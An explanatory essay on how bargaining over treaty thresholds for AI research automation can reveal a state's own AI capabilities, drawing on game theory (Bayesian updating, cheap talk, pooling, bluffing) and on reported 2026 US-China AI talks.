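# How Negotiating AI Research Automation Triggers Can Reveal a State's Own AI Capabilities

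## What is being negotiated, and what could the talks give away?

AI research automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing new ones. It could hasten both AI's benefits and its most destructive uses, and leave people understanding less about how the newest systems were developed. Rival states might therefore agree one day to duties, such as inspections or a cap on the size of training runs, that begin once automation reaches a defined level. The clause that brings such duties into force is a trigger, and the value or condition at which it takes effect is its threshold. To agree on a threshold, each side has to say what it would accept, which depends partly on how advanced its own laboratories are. A rival can therefore learn something about those laboratories from the bargaining, even if no negotiator mentions them.

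Suppose two delegations meet to draft such a clause. Delegation A proposes that the duties begin once AI progress runs at 3 times its earlier pace. Delegation B asks for a recess, then proposes 6 times. What has each delegation learned?

A may conclude that B's laboratories are already past 3, or expect to be soon, and that B wants room to keep going. B may conclude that a trigger at 3 would not constrain A at present, because A's laboratories are well short of it. Either guess could be wrong. B might have opened high out of negotiating habit, and A might have picked 3 because its intelligence service thinks B is at 4. Neither side can infer much from the other's number until both know what the 3 and the 6 measure.

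The triggers here are speed-up factors, meaning the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. If an improvement took twelve months in the earlier period and an equal one takes four months now, the factor is 3. At a factor of 6, it takes two months.

The earlier period matters as much as the number. If the pace of progress doubled between 2024 and 2026, a factor of 6 measured against 2024 would set the same threshold as a factor of 3 measured against 2026. If A had one year in mind and B the other, the two delegations would have been proposing the same threshold without realizing it.

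A state's position is how far its most advanced laboratories are from a given threshold. A state whose laboratories run at 2.5 is just short of A's threshold and far from B's. A rival would like to work out that position.

### Three ways to define the line

Companies and researchers worked on tying duties to AI capabilities before any government brought the idea into talks. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, described "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place or delay the model. One of the six capabilities Karnofsky proposed as tripwires was the ability to automate AI research and development or dramatically accelerate it. That describes a concern, but a treaty would need a trigger that two governments suspicious of each other could both apply. There are at least three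 candidates.

A trigger could take effect when **the share of AI research work that AI does** passes, say, 80%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation is the use of AI for any part of this work, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything.

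The meaning of 80% depends on whether the share is measured in hours, tasks, lines of code or money. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for the share of new code at Google that AI generates, but writing code is only one part of research. The work also changes as AI takes it over and people move from doing experiments to checking them, so the total used to calculate the share will keep changing.

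*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition of research automation that doesn't require agreement on what a unit of research is. The paper drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its Western and Chinese co-authors include researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. Under its definition, AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research once the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No laboratory is going to run this test, so both losses would have to be estimated, and the people best placed to estimate them are the laboratory's own employees.

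**The speed-up factor.** This looks at what comes out of the research and ignores who did it. The two measures are related, and a toy calculation shows how. Suppose research is a chain of steps, AI finishes its steps in no time at all, and people do the rest at their old pace. If AI has taken over a share *s* of the original working time, a project now takes 1 − *s* of the time it used to, and

speed-up factor = 1 / (1 − *s*).

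The factor is 3 if AI does two thirds of the work and 6 if it does five sixths. By this calculation, B's request would double the factor but raise the threshold for AI's share of the work only from about 67% to about 83%.

In real laboratories, experiments wait for computing power no matter how quickly somebody writes the code. Chan and colleagues list such bottlenecks, along with the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work, among the things that could limit the acceleration. A laboratory could therefore pass a threshold set at 80% of the work while speeding up by much less than a factor of 5. Progress is also hard to measure, since calculating the factor requires a metric that means the same thing in both periods.

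Clymer and colleagues avoided using the ratio here too. Their higher threshold is for AI agents to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from at most a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. They call capabilities catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

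**A score on a set of tasks.** The parties could agree on a set of research problems, with the trigger taking effect when a model solves enough of them. This is the easiest of the three to picture, because an examiner can test a model without going through a company's books. Karnofsky's version is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. A model that fails easier tests is probably not dangerous yet. One that passes the limit eval might still fall short in the real world, but no practical test could show this, and Karnofsky argues for then acting as though the capability may well be present.

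A benchmark score measures what a model can do in a test, but doesn't show how much a laboratory uses the model. A laboratory might have an excellent model and give it very little of its research to do. Chan and colleagues add that existing benchmarks focus heavily on software engineering, and that it is unclear how scores translate into faster work.

A state's position depends on which definition is used. On the same day, a laboratory can be past a task-score threshold, close to a work-share threshold and far from a speed-up threshold. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because no single one tracks automation perfectly. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it gives negotiators several numbers to argue over instead of one.

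### Who knows how close the laboratories are

A state's knowledge of its own AI capabilities is split across three layers, and its delegation may have access to only one of them.

The outermost layer is public. Anyone can read the scores of released models. Outsiders can also estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power, the two measures Chan and colleagues suggest third parties start with. Companies also publish some information about themselves, including limits they propose for their own research automation.

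Beneath that is what a government knows about its own laboratories, which can be surprisingly little. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security assessed models only before outside release, and had no mechanism for tracking the ones that companies used internally. Research automation happens internally, and a company can use a model to design its successor months before any customer or official sees the model. In 2026 Chan and colleagues were still recommending that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, so much of this reporting was probably still missing. It is harder to judge from outside how much Beijing knows about Chinese laboratories.

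Only the laboratories hold the innermost layer of information. It includes results of trials comparing staff working with and without AI, surveys of how much faster researchers think they have become, records of how they spend their days, and lists of what the AI systems are permitted to do unsupervised. Chan and colleagues would restrict some of this to auditors or a few senior officials because it is commercially sensitive. Even a laboratory with all this data may not have combined it into a single estimate of how much AI speeds up its research.

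The layers matter because a delegation can leak only what it has been told or what shaped its instructions. If an official in B's capital based B's 6 on published benchmarks and a general preference for leeway, A learns only how B's officials interpret public information that A could have read for itself. If B's ministry holds confidential reports that put its best laboratory at 4, and chose 6 to stay clear of that level, the number reveals something about those reports. This is true even if the delegates never saw them. An envoy instructed to accept "nothing below 5" may not know why, but the 5 is still informative.

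Information from the innermost layer can also reach the negotiating table without passing through the government's own files. For example, a company might hear that talks are coming and warn the ministry that a trigger of 3 would be a disaster. The ministry has no data and does not ask for any, but it raises the number. The official who presents the new number can truthfully deny knowing the information behind it.

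A cannot easily tell which of these delegations it is facing. It might think a made-up number reveals a state secret, or dismiss a number from a laboratory's internal trials as posturing.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China are the obvious pair to negotiate such a clause, and their officials discussed AI at trade consultations in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents on 20 September in Manhattan. The two sides left export controls on chips out of the discussion. China's Commerce Ministry described it as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

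Days later, around Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) carried the two official texts, which use different terms. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while China's State Council wrote "AI". Yet the White House had announced that both sides agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments have not settled on a name for the technology, which suggests they are some way from agreeing on how to measure research speed.

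The two sides also have not publicly settled how to define an incident. Incidents are the closest thing in the talks to a trigger because, once defined, they would oblige one side to alert the other. But the alert would come after something had gone wrong, and an automation trigger is supposed to take effect before then.

The clearest public sign of talks about definitions comes from the Chinese side. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (Yuyuan Tantian, "What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?") appeared in October on an account linked to China's state broadcaster, and drew on people close to the Chinese negotiators. It put a shared system for grading AI risks at the top of the agenda, covering what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. Next came which incidents each side would have to report, how quickly and with what information,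 and what happens to a side that fails to report. These are questions about thresholds, although they don't include numbers, and none of them, as written, concerns how much AI research AI does.

Bessent set out yet another agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share methods for testing models and to create the direct alert channel. Bessent had in mind testing models before release, which would miss a model that a company keeps in-house to do research. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what would qualify as a reportable incident or who would staff the channel. In that article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggested that cooperation might start with technical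 information that reveals nothing sensitive. By that standard, a speed-up threshold would be a poor place to start.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026), a brief summary, reports that they also agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. The US seems to have little political room for anything more binding. Trump rejected global regulation of AI that same day (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), and in September the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had warned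 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the Shenzhen summit was itself the exchange promised for November. Gilad Abiri still wrote that the next session was set for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a Caixin opinion article of 24 November 2026 on what the two sides should discuss next. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

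No public record shows the United States and China, or any other states, negotiating a numerical trigger for AI research automation, and no published account of a session mentions a threshold described in words. The closest text with both Chinese and Western authors is the paper by Clymer and colleagues, who did not represent any government and called their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Officials may have gone further in private, but nothing they have published suggests it, so the exchange of 3 for 6 remains hypothetical.

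## What can a rival infer from a proposal, an acceptance or a refusal?

When Delegation B refuses a threshold of 3, what A learns depends on how likely B would be to refuse if its laboratories were not close to 3. A learns nothing about the laboratories if B would refuse whatever they were doing, but it can infer that they are close to 3 if B would refuse only in that case. Most refusals fall between these extremes, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much A should change its belief.

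An observer using Bayes' rule multiplies the prior chance of each explanation by the chance of the action if that explanation were true. The observer then divides each result by the total to get the explanation's updated chance. Game theorists call an action a signal if an observer can use it in this way to update beliefs about something hidden.

Assume for now that each state compares the offer with having no agreement and gives whichever answer suits it better, without bluffing. Even then, its answer is hard to interpret. Real answers are harder still, because states have private information about their capabilities and an incentive to misrepresent it, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995).

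Suppose A's analysts think there is a 30% chance that B is near the threshold. They expect a state near the threshold to refuse 70% of the time, because the duties would soon restrict its laboratories. They expect any other state to refuse 20% of the time. Of 100 states like B, 30 would be near the threshold, and 21 of those would refuse. Of the other 70, 14 would refuse. A refusal therefore raises the chance that B is near the threshold from 30% to 60%, because 21 of the 35 refusals come from states near it. An acceptance lowers the chance to about 14%, because only 9 of the 65 states that accept are near it.

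The 70% and 20% refusal rates are guesses, and no government has a record of past answers to check them against. But A needs only their ratio to interpret a refusal. Rates of 35% and 10% would also have raised A's estimate from 30% to 60%, because a state near the threshold would still be three and a half times as likely to refuse as one that isn't.

The rule also limits wishful reading, because if one answer would make A more confident that B is near, the other must make A less confident. Before B answers, A puts the chance of a refusal at 35% and the chance of an acceptance at 65%. Weighted by those chances, A's estimates of 60% after a refusal and 14% after an acceptance average to the 30% that A started with.

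On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Three days later Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said a moratorium would mean losing the edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who saw anxiety about China behind both positions. Amodei and Johnson may both have been anxious, but the experts can't have learned this from the positions, since they would have inferred anxiety from either one.

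### A state may refuse because it is behind

The first example lumps together every state that is not near the threshold. Some of those may be so far behind that they have their own reason to refuse. Suppose the duties fall on both sides as soon as either one reaches the threshold, and include a cap on the size of training runs. The cap would then hold back the weaker state too, and freeze the gap where it stands. (If the duties bound only the state that crossed the line, a state far behind would lose little, and might welcome a low threshold.)

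Here is the same calculation with three kinds of state:

| | Near the threshold | Middle | Far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number out of 100 states | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Chance of refusing | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Number that refuse | 21 | 8 | 21 |
| Share of the 50 refusals | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Share of the 50 acceptances | 18% | 64% | 18% |

If B refuses, "near" and "far behind" now have a 42% chance each, so A learns that B is probably at one end of the range but not which end. This is called pooling, which means that states in different positions make the same move, so a rival can't use the move to tell them apart. A now learns more from an acceptance, which puts the chance that B is in the middle at 64%.

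Something like this happened with Amodei's essay, although it was one executive's proposal, not a government's. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Both governments rejected the idea within two days. Asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied that America was ahead of China and should stay there (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

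An analyst who saw the two refusals without the countries' names could not have told which state was ahead, but the stated reasons would have helped. Trump was defending a lead, while a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan complained that Amodei openly wanted to widen it. China also had a more specific grievance, because the essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. A rival that refuses a package may object to only one item in it.

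Information from outside the talks can help a rival tell the most capable states from the least capable. *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 1998) gives the example of job applicants deciding whether to mention their good school grades. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who always praises the best applicants, never praises the worst, and praises half of those in between. Middling applicants mention their grades because they can't count on the boss's praise. The best and the worst both keep quiet, but the best rely on the boss to distinguish them from the worst. When Feltovich and colleagues ran a version of this game as an experiment, many subjects in the top role learned to keep quiet.

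A can use the interviewer's method, although a leading state refuses a threshold for quite different reasons from the best applicants, who stay silent because they want the interviewer to recognise them. Suppose B's companies have just released a model that scores close to the world's best, and A would expect this of 80% of states near the threshold, 50% of those in the middle and 20% of those far behind. Given both the refusal and the release, there is a 67% chance that B is near and a 17% chance that it is far behind. But if the analysts already took the release into account when they settled on the original 30%, using it again would count it twice.

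### What each move suggests

Any negotiation of this kind involves some disclosure. In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, a survey of the economic theory, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) point out that when the relevant information is private, the parties have to learn about each other before they can identify suitable terms. Economists usually study this with a buyer and a seller haggling over a price, where neither knows the worst price the other would accept. In a negotiation over triggers, the equivalent is the lowest threshold a state would accept.

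**Proposing a number** can reveal more than a yes or a no, because the proposer chooses from a range of numbers. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, a 1983 paper by Chatterjee and Samuelson, a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers, and each side's offer rises with its own valuation of the object. Ausubel and colleagues give the formula for a simple case in which each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller asks for 0.25 plus two thirds of her valuation, so if the object is worth 0.3 to her, she asks for 0.45.

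She has padded her price by half, but anyone who knows the formula can still find her limit by subtracting the quarter and multiplying by one and a half, which gives 0.3. In the same way, if A knows that B's ministry always adds 2 to its laboratories' current speed-up factor, A can infer from a proposal of 6 that the current factor is 4. If the ministry might have doubled the figure instead, the factor could also be 3. How well A can infer the factor depends on how well it knows B's habits.

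A state that proposes a high number may be ahead, which is how A might read B's 6, or it may be behind and want time to catch up before a cap applies to both sides. A state that proposes a low number may be behind and want to restrain the leader soon, or it may be ahead and want to freeze the gap while it still leads. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, inferred from the American calls for a slowdown that a company that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. The calls don't establish that motive, because a company with a comfortable lead could have made the same proposal out of fear of losing control of its systems, a risk AI executives had been warning about.

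A proposal also specifies a measure, which may favour one side. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits for AI developers based partly on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that a naive version of the measure would make models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit only because they break text into smaller pieces. This doesn't show that OpenAI intended the effect, but it does mean that A can't infer much from the limit B proposes until A works out how both sides' laboratories would score on the measure.

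**Accepting quickly** tends to look like weakness. In the model in *Overeagerness* (Sadowski, 2016), less capable job applicants have worse alternatives, so they are keen to avoid rejection. More capable applicants can risk seeming less interested, and do so to avoid looking desperate. By this logic, a state that accepts a threshold of 3 within an hour may fear what its rival will do without an agreement. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes a similar worry about nuclear talks, that officials who seem too eager might convince the other side it can demand concessions in unrelated disputes.

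A more mundane explanation is that B's laboratories are at 1.2 and a trigger at 3 seems a long way off. But a state that is ahead could also accept quickly, because its researchers may have seen something that frightened them or because it may see a chance to lock in its advantage. A should also ask whether B's delegates checked with their capital before accepting. If they accepted on the spot, their instructions already allowed 3, and somebody at home had considered that number or a lower one before they left.

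Even a state that likes an offer may hesitate to accept it. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than bargaining*, considers a government making peace offers to a rebel group that might be weak or strong. If a weak group reveals itself by accepting a tough offer, the government will impose worse terms later. This prevents the government from learning the rebels' strength from their responses to its offers. Similarly, if B expects A to reopen the threshold after B readily accepts it, B will rarely accept readily, and A will have few such acceptances to learn from.

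**Refusing** reveals more when the refusal is narrow. If a state rejects a trigger of 3 but is willing to discuss a different one, that suggests its objection is to the number itself, which fits a state whose laboratories are close to 3. A state that rejects any trigger tells A less, because it may fear being frozen in second place or may object to restrictions in general.

Senior Chinese advisers gave a broad answer in Hong Kong at the turn of December 2026. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This position rules out a general slowdown at any speed, so it doesn't reveal whether Chinese laboratories are at 2 or at 6. It would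 suit a country that is catching up, but Trump's answer in September was not very different.

**Countering** gives A evidence about both sides of B's limit. By refusing 3 and proposing 6, B shows that 3 is too low and that 6 would do, so its limit is probably between them. A can also learn from how serious the counter is. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models two states that bargain while they fight, one of which doesn't know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong. The weak opponent accepts the first offer, the moderately strong one makes a counteroffer that the other side can accept, and the very strong one asks for something it knows the other side will reject.

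Slantchev (2006), in a correction under the same title, reported a mistake in how the original proof calculated the uninformed side's beliefs, so that exact sequence is better read as an illustration than as a theorem, but the reasoning still applies. If B answers 3 with 4, it probably wants a deal and has a limit not far from 4. If it answers 3 with 50, it isn't really bargaining over the number and would rather go without an agreement for now. A leader confident of winning the race might do that, and so might a state far behind if any trigger that took effect soon would leave it there. A real delegation can refuse without making a counteroffer, and Slantchev notes that counteroffers are so revealing in the model partly because the players have to make them.

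**Delaying** does little harm to a state with a good alternative. In Cramton (1984), *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, a seller who values her object highly has little to gain from a sale, so she gets through the round by making an offer that no buyer would accept. A seller who values the object less has more to gain, so she loses more by waiting and doesn't imitate the first one. The delay shows that the seller's valuation is above a certain level, but not how far above, since every seller above that level stalls like this. Cramton also found that less information comes out in each round when the parties lose little by waiting. Talks without a deadline could go on for a long time while A learns very little.

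Delay does little harm to a state that leads in AI if its laboratories are pulling further ahead each month. If the gap is closing, the state behind benefits from waiting, so A should expect it to stall negotiations. A therefore can't infer anything from a delay until it knows whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

B might also be stalling because it is unsure about A. Li (2007) analyses a bargainer who doesn't know how patient the other side is and can pause the talks to gather information before making an offer. A bargainer who is already quite sure about the opponent doesn't gather any, while an unsure one in some cases continues until it is sure enough. B's delegates may therefore have spent the recess before proposing 6 trying to work out what A's 3 meant, and the delay may have had nothing to do with B's own laboratories.

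**Asking questions** can reveal what a delegation is thinking about. Suppose B asks how the speed-up factor would treat experiments that AI agents design and run overnight without supervision. B's laboratories may already run such experiments, or B may hope to learn how A's laboratories run them. A's inference depends on whether a state without such experiments would have thought to ask. Researchers have published long lists of cases in which automation is hard to measure, and B could have taken its question from one of them. If the question contains a detail that appears in no published paper, it more likely came from a laboratory. Questions about the wording of a definition can be especially revealing because they may contain such details.

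### Narrowing the range with 2, 4 and 8

By making several offers, A can set both an upper and a lower limit on B's position. Suppose the trigger is of the simplest kind, which binds only a state whose own laboratories reach the threshold, and that B refuses any threshold its laboratories have already reached and accepts any other. If B refuses thresholds of 2 and 4 times its laboratories' earlier pace but accepts 8, they must be running at between 4 and 8 times that pace. Offering 6 would halve that range, and offering 5 or 7 would halve it again, so five answers in all would locate the multiple to within one point.

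Similarly, the seller in Cramton's model infers from each refusal the most the object could be worth to the buyer, and sets the next price accordingly.

Real answers would be less conclusive. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be in any of four bands (below 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and above 8), and B refuses a threshold 70% of the time if it has reached it and 20% of the time if it hasn't. If B refuses thresholds of 2 and 4 but accepts 8, the chance that it is between 4 and 8 rises from 25% to 57%. The remaining chances are 22% for above 8, 16% for 2 to 4, and 5% for below 2.

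Even this is optimistic, because it treats the three answers as independent evidence. If both refusals came from one minister who dislikes low numbers on principle, the second adds almost nothing to the first.

B may also refuse an offer because it expects a better one. Suppose a seller asks for 50, and the buyer expects her to ask for 45 in the next round. The buyer values a gain in the next round at 80% of the same gain today. If the object is worth 70 to him, buying now gains him 20. Waiting gains him 25, which is worth 20 today. Anyone who values the object at less than 70 does better to wait, so a refusal at 50 shows only that the buyer values it at less than 70.

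A's series of 2, 4 and 8 has the same flaw, since B learns from it that refusing brings a higher threshold. Fearon (2021) describes a case in which the opponent's only secret is what fighting costs it, and offers follow one another quickly. The proposer can't credibly promise not to improve its offer after a refusal, so it can no longer tell weak opponents from tough ones, and the two sides settle almost at once on terms close to the minimum that the toughest would accept. In that position, A would agree to something like 8 without finding out whether B would have accepted 4.

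The series measures the lowest threshold that B will accept, not its laboratories' current speed. A treaty takes time to come into force, and B will want to allow for progress in the meantime. If it leaves a margin of 1 to 2 points, a lowest acceptable threshold between 4 and 8 could mean that its laboratories are running at anything from 2 to 7.

If the duties bind both sides once either reaches the threshold, B might refuse thresholds of 2 and 4 because it thinks A's laboratories are about to reach them. A state running at 1.5 could therefore give the same three answers as a state running at 5. In that case, A would learn the range in which B places A's laboratories, rather than the range B's own are in.

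### Refusals that have little to do with position

Domestic politics can lead a state to refuse regardless of what its laboratories are doing. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine a US president reaching an arms control agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it. Suppose, in the first example, that politics makes B refuse half the time regardless of its position, and that B otherwise answers as before. B would then refuse 85% of the time if it is near the threshold and 60% of the time if it is not. A refusal would raise the chance that B is near from 30% to only 38%.

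An acceptance still lowers the probability to 14%, because the political pressure only adds refusals. A will hear acceptances half as often, but each is as informative as before. Pressure to accept would instead give A reason to discount acceptances. A president who badly wants a successful summit, for example, might accept a threshold that the laboratories hate.

Ideology can work in the same way as domestic opposition. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for China and said Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. If that is the whole explanation, China would refuse such a pause whether it was ahead or behind. A can test for a motive like this by offering a threshold, such as 1,000, that is too high to affect anyone for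 years. If B refuses that as well, it is objecting to something other than the threshold's level.

States also differ in how dangerous they think AI is. Finke assumes that, when governments choose conditions for relaxing a cap on training runs, those more worried about large-scale risks would care less about both keeping their freedom of action and how easily everyone can verify the conditions. Two states with identical laboratories could therefore give opposite answers to the same proposal because one is more worried about AI.

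If a state refuses because it says it distrusts verification, that may be weak evidence that it is ahead. It may expect its rival to cheat, which is a reason to refuse whether it is ahead or behind. But it may instead fear that inspectors will learn too much, and that fear should be strongest in the state whose laboratories have the most worth stealing.

B's government may also be wrong about its own laboratories. Kanchwala reports that Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, warned at the Hong Kong meeting that even frontier companies may not foresee when a model will exceed its limits. A ministry that relies on those companies is unlikely to know better. Suppose B's government is wrong one time in four about whether it is near the threshold, and answers according to what it believes. In the first example, a refusal then raises the chance that B is near the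 threshold from 30% to 43% instead of 60%, and an acceptance lowers it to 21% instead of 14%.

B might discover a mistake of this kind during the talks, because preparing for them could finally prompt the ministry to ask its companies for figures. If B accepted a threshold of 3 in the spring and withdrew in the autumn, with the same government in office and no change to the text, A would have good reason to suspect that someone in B's government had just seen a figure above 3.

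## Can a state hide its position by bluffing or staying silent?

So far B has answered each offer without considering what A would conclude from the answer. But if B knows that A will take a refusal of 3 as a sign that B's laboratories are close to 3, B has reason to mislead A. It can lie, propose a threshold it doesn't want, or refuse to discuss its laboratories.

### What costless statements can convey

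The simplest bluff is a false statement. Suppose B's chief negotiator says over dinner that the country's laboratories are nowhere near a factor of 3. Game theorists call this cheap talk because B gives up nothing and commits to nothing by saying it, and A can't check it.

In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, Wolitzky (2024) points out that one possible outcome of cheap talk is always "babbling", where the speaker's words have no connection with the truth and the listener ignores them. Two sides with directly opposed interests can't do better than that, but if their interests are identical, the speaker can tell the truth.

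*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes communication between two sides whose interests are only partly aligned. The speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the true value, and conveys less as the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose A thinks B's speed-up factor is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 11, and will plan around its best guess. B would prefer that guess to be 1 point too low, but not far off, because a badly mistaken A might reject a treaty that B would like. If A believed exact figures, B would say 5 when the truth was 6. A would expect this and add 1, so B would say 4, and so on until the figures became meaningless.

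A vaguer statement can still be believable. Suppose B wants A's guess to be 1 point too low. B says only "above 8" or "below 8", and A guesses the middle of whichever range it hears, which is 9.5 or 4.5. If B is at 9, it wants A to guess 8, and 9.5 is closer to 8 than 4.5 is, so B tells the truth. If B is at 7, it wants A to guess 6, and the truth again serves it better. But if B wants A's guess to be 2 points too low, the dividing line has to move up to 10, and A learns very little from "below 10". At 2.5 points or more, A can't believe anything B says about the factor. Two states racing for a military advantage may well want to mislead each other by at least that much.

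In this example, the unwelcome statement is also more precise, since "above 8" leaves a range of 3 points and "below 8" leaves 7. A should generally find B's admissions easier to believe than its reassurances.

Cheap talk can work better when there is more than one issue. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, found that states bargaining over two issues can change each other's beliefs dramatically with costless signals. In a commercial example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and the buyer wants at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. B might similarly be believable when it says it objects more to inspections than to the number. Wolitzky is unsure how robust the result is, because a seller who even slightly prefers to sell one of the goods might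 recommend that one regardless.

A may also be able to compare two sources. If B's ministry and its largest AI company both know the factor, and both would suffer if their accounts differed, each has a reason to tell the truth as long as it expects the other to. But they could agree on a false account beforehand.

### A proposal that the other side might accept

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make without penalty, to statements that can't be false. A proposed threshold falls between these extremes because B can name any number but could be bound by it if A accepts.

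Suppose B's laboratories are at 2.5 and gain a point every six months, so they will reach 3 in three months and 6 in 21 months. The duties bind only a state whose own laboratories reach the threshold. B wants a threshold of 6 but proposes 3 to make A think B's laboratories are far from 3.

Say that each month under the duties costs B 1 unit, and each month in which A underestimates B is worth half a unit to B, perhaps because A spends less on trying to catch up. There are two outcomes:

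- **A refuses.** The two sides settle on 6, as they would have done without the bluff, and A goes on underestimating B for a year. B gains 6 units.
- **A accepts.** The duties start 18 months earlier than they would have with a threshold of 6, which costs B 18 units. A also discovers the truth when they start, so B gets only three months of being underestimated, worth 1.5 units. B loses 16.5 units overall.

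The bluff is worth trying only if the chance that A accepts is below about 27%. That is a problem for B because A may well want a low threshold. When A proposed a threshold of 3, B could have looked relaxed by agreeing, but would then have had three months before the duties began.

B can make the bluff safer by attaching a condition that A is sure to reject, such as an end to all export controls on chips. A should therefore consider whether it could accept the whole package before drawing any conclusion from the number. Weak verification also makes bluffing safer, because B could agree to a threshold of 3 and not disclose when its laboratories reached it. If the duties bind both sides as soon as either reaches the threshold, the restrictions on A would offset some of B's loss.

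A can test the offer by asking for a draft text. If B offered the 3 only for show, its lawyers will probably object to the draft.

A state that is far behind might bluff in the other direction, proposing a trigger of 6 to make its laboratories look more advanced. If A accepts, the bluffing state gives up the chance to restrain A at 3.

### What keeps pooling stable

A state can hide its position without lying by pooling, which means that states with different capabilities all make the same move. But one of those states may do better by making a different move.

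Suppose that states at 1.5, 2.5 and 5 all propose a threshold of 6. The state at 1.5 is giving something up, because a threshold of 3 would restrain a faster rival sooner. It might still propose 6 if looking slow would cost it more, for example because A would then drive a harder bargain on trade. It might also propose 6 if A would dismiss a 3 as a bluff. If neither is true, it will propose 3. A will then know that any state still proposing 6 is at 2.5 or 5, and the state at 2.5 has lost some of its cover. Pooling is therefore stable when no state expects to gain from a different move, given what its rival would make of that move. (Agreed procedures can also make everyone's moves look alike.)

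*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains why a strong state might want to look weak, even though strength usually brings better terms. If talks fail and a war follows, the strong state does better against an opponent that hasn't prepared. In Slantchev's model, one state makes a demand and the other either accepts it or fights. Before fighting, the second state can buy extra arms, which are worth the cost only against a strong opponent. If the first state is weak, it makes a small demand. If it is strong, it sometimes makes a large one, which its opponent is more likely to reject and will arm against. At other times it makes the same small demand as a weak state, accepting a worse deal for the chance to fight an unprepared opponent.

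A strong state can't feign weakness too often, or its opponent will arm anyway. Suppose that 60 of 100 states are strong, and that an opponent will arm if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance of facing a strong one. If all 40 weak states and 10 of the strong ones make the small demand, exactly 20% of small demands come from strong states, so the opponent doesn't arm. If an eleventh strong state joined them, the share would rise above 20% and the opponent would arm.

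Slantchev also found that strong states feign weakness less often when surprise would do more damage, because an opponent with more to lose takes precautions even if it thinks the other side is probably weak. Strong states feign weakness more often when precautions are expensive.

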